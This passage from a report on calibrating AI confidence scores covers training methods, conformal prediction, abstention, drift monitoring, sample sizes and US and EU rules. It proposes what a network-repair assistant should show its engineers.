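*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score only to the stated confidence. When the model is about to write a number from 0 to 100, the method averages the squared errors that the possible numbers would produce, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. Training reduces this average.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took the target from the model's internal activity instead. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that uses the activity just before an answer to estimate whether the answer will be right. They replaced the confidence scores in the model's past responses with the probe's estimates and trained a model on the edited text. The trained model outputs the better score itself, so its users don't need access to the internal activity.

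*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward for a right answer is smaller if the two scores differ, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger if the model was confident in its reasoning.

The table compares ECE with and without calibration training. For the last two rows, "without" means a model that had received ordinary reinforcement learning.

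| Method and model | Familiar tasks, without → with | Unfamiliar tasks, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Probe method, Qwen3 14B | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.54 → 0.11 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3 8B | 0.32 → 0.15 | 0.48 → 0.17 |

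The rows come from different tests, so they do not show which method is best. For example, the unfamiliar tasks used to test the probe method were all factual questions, like those in its training. On mathematics, the probe's scores still helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, but its percentages no longer matched how often the answers were correct. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, also found that calibration on unfamiliar tasks remained difficult.

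A model's ECE on unfamiliar tasks can fall even when its confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, RL-ARC reduced its ECE on other subjects to 0.16, but AUROC was only 0.54. Much of the improvement must have come from lower confidence overall. The training can also reduce accuracy. A Llama model solved 59.5% of the mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning, 56.7% after RL-ARC and 52.1% after RLCR.

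These experiments used fairly small open models. Most organisations that buy access to a large commercial model must rely on the supplier to retrain it.

### A set of answers instead of a number

Conformal prediction gives the operator a list of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 80%. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability to every possible cause of a network fault. The organisation takes nine past faults with known causes and looks up the probability that the assistant gave to the true cause each time:

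0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10.

With *n* past cases, the cut-off is the *k*th highest value, where *k* is (*n* + 1) times the target, rounded up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.30. For each new fault, the assistant lists every cause with a probability of at least 0.30. The engineer sees "module or cable" if the assistant gives 0.50 to the module, 0.35 to the cable and 0.15 to everything else, but only "module" if it gives the module 0.92.

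If the new fault is drawn from the same mix as the nine old ones, the probability given to its true cause is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten such probabilities. It meets the cut-off in eight of those positions, so the list contains the true cause at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the assistant's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities lead to longer lists.

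Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over cases, so the lists can still miss the right answer too often in unfamiliar cases. The guarantee also depends on the new cases resembling the old ones and on the assistant producing its probabilities in the same way.

Even a change of software settings can make conformal prediction miss its target for how often its lists of answers contain the right one. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%. They varied the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers. When the settings were the same for calibration and use, the lists contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings differed but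 the models and the kind of questions stayed the same, that rate fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst case.

These figures apply to one choice of settings when the model is in use. Other combinations did little harm or made the lists too cautious. An organisation can protect itself by calibrating under every setting it might use and keeping the most cautious cut-off, though this makes the lists longer.

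Changes in the world are harder to prepare for. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks, which did not involve language models, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. How often the prediction sets contained the right answer fell by anywhere from less than 1% to more than 70%, depending on the task. Standard tests flagged changes in the data for all eight tasks but barely helped predict which would fail badly.

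### Handing doubtful cases to people

A system can also withhold a recommendation when its score is low and pass the case to a person. This is called abstention, and it trades the number of cases the system handles against its error rate. The 1,000 recommendations from the recalibration example give these choices:

| Recommendations shown | Share of cases | Errors among those shown | Right recommendations withheld |
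|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 25% | 0 |
| Raw score of 90% or more | 80% | 17.5% | 90 |
| Raw score of 99% | 50% | 10% | 300 |

No threshold gets the error rate below 10%, because a tenth of the recommendations scored 99% are wrong and the scores do not distinguish them from the rest. Recalibration would only relabel the thresholds in this table. The organisation would then know that a raw score of 99% means a 90% chance of being right, and would not promise its operators one error in a hundred.

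A threshold that used to work can stop working after poor recalibration. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a score of at least 50%, a Platt conversion fitted on other tasks reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. This made decisions worse overall, even though the scores improved on standard measures.

Some researchers train models directly to decide when to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a model that receives an accuracy target with each question and answers only if it estimates that it can meet the target. A 30-billion-parameter version was less overconfident than one trained with RLCR and had a better overall score. A 4-billion-parameter version was also less overconfident but had a worse overall score.

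The benefit of abstention also depends on the people who receive the cases. In the last row of the table, they get 500 cases, and the system's withheld recommendation was right in 300 of them. If they have no time for the extra work, or find the same cases hard, as the workers predicting incomes did, total errors may not fall even if the system's error rate does.

### False inputs and untested conditions

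None of these methods can detect a false input, such as the wrong port in the Leeds inventory. The invented alternatives, the separate claims and the list of likely causes would all depend on the same wrong entry, and recalibration would lower the scores for correct entries too. Training can even reinforce an error, because the Brier reward compares each answer with an answer key. If the key is out of date, the model gets the highest reward for being confident in the outdated answer.

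The methods also cannot make up for a lack of testing under new conditions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example. Suppose all the new cases look alike to the system, and its answers to them could be right either 25% or 75% of the time. Without marked answers from the new conditions, the data are the same either way, so any method must give the same score. That score will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of the two rates.

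A method can do better if some assumption about the new conditions is true, such as that only the mix of questions has changed and each question is as likely to get a right answer as before. Some methods also work fairly well in practice. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates scores against agreement between answers instead of marked examples. When the language of the questions changed, the method's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

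The order of the scores is often more stable than the percentages, but it can fail too. On very hard biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.5, which means the scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Correcting the percentages could not have fixed this. An operator would have needed questions with known answers to discover the problem.

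## What validation and other information should operators see?

Operators need to know how often the system has been right on cases like the current one, how much evidence supports that figure, and what makes the current case doubtful. They can't learn any of this from a score of 92%. The organisation has to collect most of this information in advance, starting with past recommendations whose outcomes it knows.

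### How many past cases are enough?

Past cases are good evidence for a new one if they involve the same task, site, data sources, prompt and model version. A change in any of these can alter the model's accuracy or the meaning of its scores, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol was switched from charts to financial documents. A supplier's results from other networks are a reason to try the assistant in Leeds, but they do not measure its accuracy there. The assistant's advice should also be checked against the equipment itself, because checking it against the inventory would repeat the inventory's mistakes.

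Suppose the assistant was right in 95 of 100 such cases. Its long-run accuracy is then probably between about 89% and 98%, so the engineer still can't tell whether the advice fails one time in nine or one time in 50. This range is called a 95% confidence interval because ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. The term has nothing to do with the model's confidence.

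To measure an accuracy of *p* with a margin of error of *d* on either side, an organisation needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

cases. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 460. A margin of one point takes four times as many. These numbers apply to each group for which the organisation wants a separate figure. If old links account for a tenth of all faults, the company must collect about 4,600 cases to get 460 from old links.

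A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a system that makes no errors in 300 cases could still have an error rate of about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so a claim of 99.9% accuracy would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

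All these calculations assume the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 cases came from 20 incidents with five recommendations each, and that results within an incident have a correlation of 0.5. They then contain about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33 independent cases, and the range widens to roughly 82–99%.

Few organisations will collect the larger numbers of cases before the system changes. If ten suitable cases arrive each week, collecting 460 takes almost a year, and the supplier may meanwhile replace the model several times. Most displayed percentages will therefore be based on fewer cases, which is a good reason to show the number of cases beside the percentage.

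### Missing and delayed outcomes

Suppose the supplier last changed the assistant's prompt on 1 September 2026. Since then, the assistant has recommended a new module 131 times on links whose port an engineer had confirmed. The company knows the result in 120 of these cases, and the new module stopped the packet loss in 104 of them, or 87%. The success rate for all 131 cases could be anywhere from 79%, if the 11 missing cases were all failures, to 88%, if they were all successes. The company can't assume that the missing cases resemble the others, because engineers may be more likely to write a note when a repair fails. When an engineer rejects a recommendation, the company may never learn whether it would have worked.

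Some outcomes also take time to appear. Fitting a new module can stop the packet loss for a day just because the engineer pushed a loose cable back in. The company might therefore count a repair as successful only if the loss does not return within 14 days. It has to leave all recommendations from the past 14 days out of the record, including those that have already failed. Otherwise recent failures would enter the record before recent successes, and the assistant would look worse than it is.

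Records of what people did with a model's advice are also useful. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Their review changed many outcomes, but reviewers can also be wrong, and the totals do not show how many of the AI's approvals were mistakes.

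A random sample helps find errors that nobody would otherwise look for. The company could have engineers fully check 50 recommendations a year, chosen at random regardless of score. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about eight hours.

### Drift and retesting

Drift is a gradual change in the cases, the data or the system that makes old results a less reliable guide to current performance. Monitoring outcomes can reveal it, but slowly. Suppose an assistant is normally wrong 8% of the time, 50 outcomes arrive each month, and the company investigates whenever eight or more are errors. The company will have a false alarm in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the error rate doubles to 16%, the chance of an alarm is 56% in any one month and 91% within three months. In those three months, operators would receive about 12 more wrong recommendations than usual.

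Other signs appear sooner because they don't depend on outcomes. Examples are a rise in missing inputs, in new types of equipment or in the share of advice that engineers reject. As in the supply-chain study from the pandemic, these signs show that something has changed but not whether accuracy has fallen, so they are best treated as a reason to check a few dozen recent cases by hand.

The company can test a new model or prompt without waiting, by keeping a set of solved cases and running both the old and new versions on them. Suppose the old version gets 92% of 400 cases right and the new one 88.5%. If these percentages came from two different sets of cases, the gap could easily be due to chance. But because both versions ran on the same cases, the company can see that the new version failed on 24 that the old one got right and succeeded on only 10 that the old one got wrong. If the versions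 were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

The retest should cover the scores as well as the answers, because a new version with the same accuracy may need a different threshold. The company also needs to keep adding recent cases to the set. Some of these cases should stay hidden from the people who write the prompt, who might otherwise adjust it until it does well on the test. Solved cases can't show how engineers will react to the new version's advice, so results from actual use still matter.

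### Why is this case doubtful?

A low score does not tell an operator what to do next, because the best response depends on the cause.

| Source of doubt | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Leeds has two links | Say which link |
| Thin evidence | The logs cover only ten minutes | Collect more logs |
| Conflicting sources | The inventory and the router give different ports | Find out which is current |
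| Unfamiliar case | The module is a new type | Do a full check |
| Chance | The fault comes and goes | Prepare for either result |

The last row describes uncertainty that more information would not remove, which statisticians call aleatoric. They call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that military analysts especially need to see epistemic uncertainty, because they will often use unfamiliar systems on data unlike the training data. Tomsett and colleagues also want analysts to see an explanation of each output.

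Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies enemy vehicles in images. If the explanation shows that the program relied on a vehicle's camouflage, an analyst who knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles will doubt the result. If the enemy has introduced a new pattern, the explanation could be meaningless because the image is unlike anything in the training data, but high epistemic uncertainty would alert the analyst. Tomsett and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the program can detect unfamiliar images.

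One method replaces each probability with numbers that also show how much evidence supports it. For a choice between two causes, the program outputs two positive numbers, and the first divided by their sum is the probability of the first cause. Outputs of 9 and 1 give 90%, and so do 90 and 10. But the first pair represents little evidence and is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 66% to almost 100%, while the second pair represents more evidence and narrows the range to about 83–95%.

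A language model that writes advice doesn't normally produce such numbers. Asking it why it is unsure can help, as Matsnev found with agents that separately estimated whether a request lacked details. But in the tests with contradictory passages, models often stayed as confident as before, so relying on a model to report a conflict would be unwise. Ordinary software can compare the port in the inventory with the port on the router, measure how many hours the logs cover, and look up whether the company has ever tested the assistant on this type of module.

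### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, addresses a similar problem by distinguishing likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen or is true. Intelligence analysts who express it in words choose from seven bands, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, including its logic and the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

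By this standard, "92% confident" states a likelihood but labels it as confidence. An intelligence analyst might take it to mean that the claim has good sources, when it may be a chatbot's guess about a ship's manifest. ICD 203 also requires analysts to distinguish source information from assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternatives, and explain how the age of the information affects the uncertainty. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgement. An AI recommendation could include the same information.

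But the agencies' own experience is a reason to be wary of adding a second label. A research paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), completed in 2019, found that analysts and their readers had long been confused about what confidence levels meant. The 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them. The 2015 version separated them from likelihood, but the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

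Part of the difficulty is that the two judgements depend on the same facts. The paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, and that confidence in this judgement is low. It calls this nonsensical because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. The paper considers improving the levels, replacing them or leaving them alone, and calls for more research. For an AI display, giving the underlying facts, such as "120 similar cases" or "last confirmed in December 2023", would be simpler than summarizing them as "moderate".

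### An example display

The Leeds assistant's message could look like this:

| | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| First step | Log in to the router and confirm that the link uses port 12 (1 minute) |
| Recommendation | If it does, replace the optical module in port 12 |
| Record on similar faults | With the port confirmed, a new module stopped the loss in 104 of 120 cases (87%; long-run rate probably 79–92%) |
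| Weakest fact | The port number comes from the inventory; an auditor last saw the cable there in December 2023 |
| Not searched | Work orders from the past month |
| Leading alternative | A damaged cable, the cause in 11 of the 16 cases where a new module did not help |
| What would change the advice | The link uses another port, or the module is sending light at normal strength |
| Tested range | This fault and module type, with the model and prompt in use since 1 September 2026; this case is inside the range |

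The 87% applies only if the port is right. As in the earlier example, a three-year-old inventory entry has an 83% chance of still being correct, so a new module in port 12 has a 72% chance of working before anyone checks the port. That is below the engineer's 80% threshold, but an engineer who saw only "92% confident" would have replaced the module straight away. Replacing it without checking the port would waste 14 minutes on average. Checking the port first, and doing the full ten-minute check only if the entry is wrong, takes about eight minutes on average, including the time wasted when a new module does not help.

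If the company had never tested this type of module, the display should move the line on the tested range to the top and remove the record. If the 87% stayed on the screen with a small warning, the engineer might still use it even though it does not apply.

### What the rules require

The main rules cover parts of such a display, but none requires all of it. Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. None of the three articles requires a confidence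 score for each output.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises companies to keep preparing. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered the analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship, even if they had worked for a European army.

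In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. To meet this criterion, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups for whom its accuracy is untested or varies a lot. It also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs for the individual patient. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

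A separate American duty to provide such information is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic. These include who paid for the tool, which patients it is intended for, and how its developers validated and monitor it. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from ONC, the office that certifies this software, removes the duty from 28 December. The rule also ends a duty to manage the tools' risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that this duty included federal audits of how developers monitor drift.

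The office cited, among other reasons, the cost of compliance and how rarely clinicians opened the information during care. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the information's main readers were the hospital staff who choose and supervise such tools. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their contracts and again with every model update.

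Hospitals will still get some information, because a developer who wants to avoid device regulation must let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation. But this is a condition for one exemption, and it does not require anyone to keep measuring accuracy at a particular hospital.

| | Evidence about the system | Information about the case | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Expected accuracy, known limits | What users need to interpret the output | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
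| FDA guidance | Data, validation, study results | Missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Not binding |
| ICD 203 | Quality and age of sources | Likelihood, causes of uncertainty, alternatives, indicators | Binding on US intelligence agencies |

ICD 203's requirements for information about a single case come closest to the example display, but they are meant for human analysts and do not mention measured accuracy on similar cases. The two sets of rules for AI emphasize measured accuracy more than information about the single case.

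### Too much to read and too little time

Operators may not use information just because it is available, as with the clinicians who never opened the 31 facts. Reading the extra lines also takes time. An engineer who spends 20 seconds on them for each of 100 recommendations a day loses 33 minutes. In the Leeds case, reading the lines saves almost six minutes compared with acting at once. Reading them is therefore worthwhile if such a case occurs at least once in about every 17 recommendations, but wastes time if it occurs once in 50.

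The FDA guidance recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available on request. For the Leeds engineer, that means the first step, the recommendation, the record and the weakest fact. If every record is recent and confirmed, the assistant can omit the line on the weakest fact, so that the engineer learns to pay attention when it appears. The details of how the company counted the 120 cases belong in a file for the people who decide whether to keep using the assistant.

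In an emergency, even four lines may be too many to read. The FDA does not accept that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is critical and urgent, so it still regulates software for such decisions as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not specified which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA's guidance also states that urgency increases automation bias, a claim the pathology experiment only partly supports.

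A hurried operator can't be expected to check whether a case falls within the range the system was tested on. Software should do that and withhold the recommendation if the case falls outside. In a related proposal for military decision support, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says commanders should decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system.

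### Should the display include a number at all?

People who saw answers without a confidence score tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and an operator who has worked out a threshold needs a probability to compare with it. These are reasons to show scores, though there are also good arguments for leaving them off the screen. High scores can make wrong advice more persuasive, and changing the prompt can shift scores overnight. A system can also withhold uncertain recommendations without showing a score.

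It is reasonable to show a separate score for each case only if the score has distinguished right advice from wrong in local results. Suppose the Leeds company divides its 120 cases by the assistant's raw score. A new module worked in 56 of the 64 cases with higher scores (88%) and 48 of the 56 with lower ones (86%). The score was almost no help in telling good recommendations from bad, so the example display gives the overall record and leaves out the 92%. With so few cases, the company could have missed a true difference of up to about 14 points, so it should repeat the comparison as more results arrive.

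If the higher-scoring cases had succeeded much more often, the display could have shown each group's success rate. If the company had no results, "not tested on this kind of fault" would be more useful than any percentage.

### What if there is no right answer to count?

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that validation and calibration help least when a system proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy will do, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a false pattern may succeed. Pfaff would instead judge the "fit" of the people and machines together, meaning whether they pick out relevant information, produce plausible explanations and revise them when events prove them wrong.

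Confidence scores can be checked even when nobody can know the answer in advance, just as forecasters can check how often it rained when they predicted a 70% chance. A wartime recommendation is harder to check because wars offer few comparable cases and a commander's action changes what the enemy does. For such a recommendation, the line with the record would have to state that no comparable cases exist. The sources, the alternatives and the signs that would change the advice would still be useful. Pfaff's three kinds of fit could help a staff review its own work, but the commentary includes no scale for measuring them, so a commander could not use them to compare two systems.

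### Which proposals have been tested on operators?

Most of these proposals rest on argument and professional experience. Tomsett and colleagues illustrate theirs with an invented scenario, and Pfaff draws on military theory and cognitive science. CSET's review of proposed uses of military AI recommends training and examining operators, recertifying units regularly, recording incidents and limiting deployment. It does not measure how much these sensible precautions reduce errors. The FDA guidance leaves it to developers to find out whether clinicians understand what they see, and says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

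Experiments have tested a few of the parts. West Point cadets, unlike members of the public, took account of how well the AI had been tested, so the value of a line on the tested range may depend on training. The census workers saw a record much like the one in the example display, but it did not improve their decisions, probably because they had no better source of information when the AI was unsure. The Leeds engineer has one, because the display points to a one-minute check. We don't know whether engineers would do that check or skip to the recommendation.

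The company could find out by giving its engineers solved cases, showing the plain score for half the cases and the full display for the rest. It would count how often they accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, and measure how long they took. Because 87% of the recommendations are right, an engineer would see only about four wrong ones in 30 ordinary cases, so the test needs either many engineers or an unusually high share of errors. A high share would save time but might make the engineers more suspicious than they are at work.
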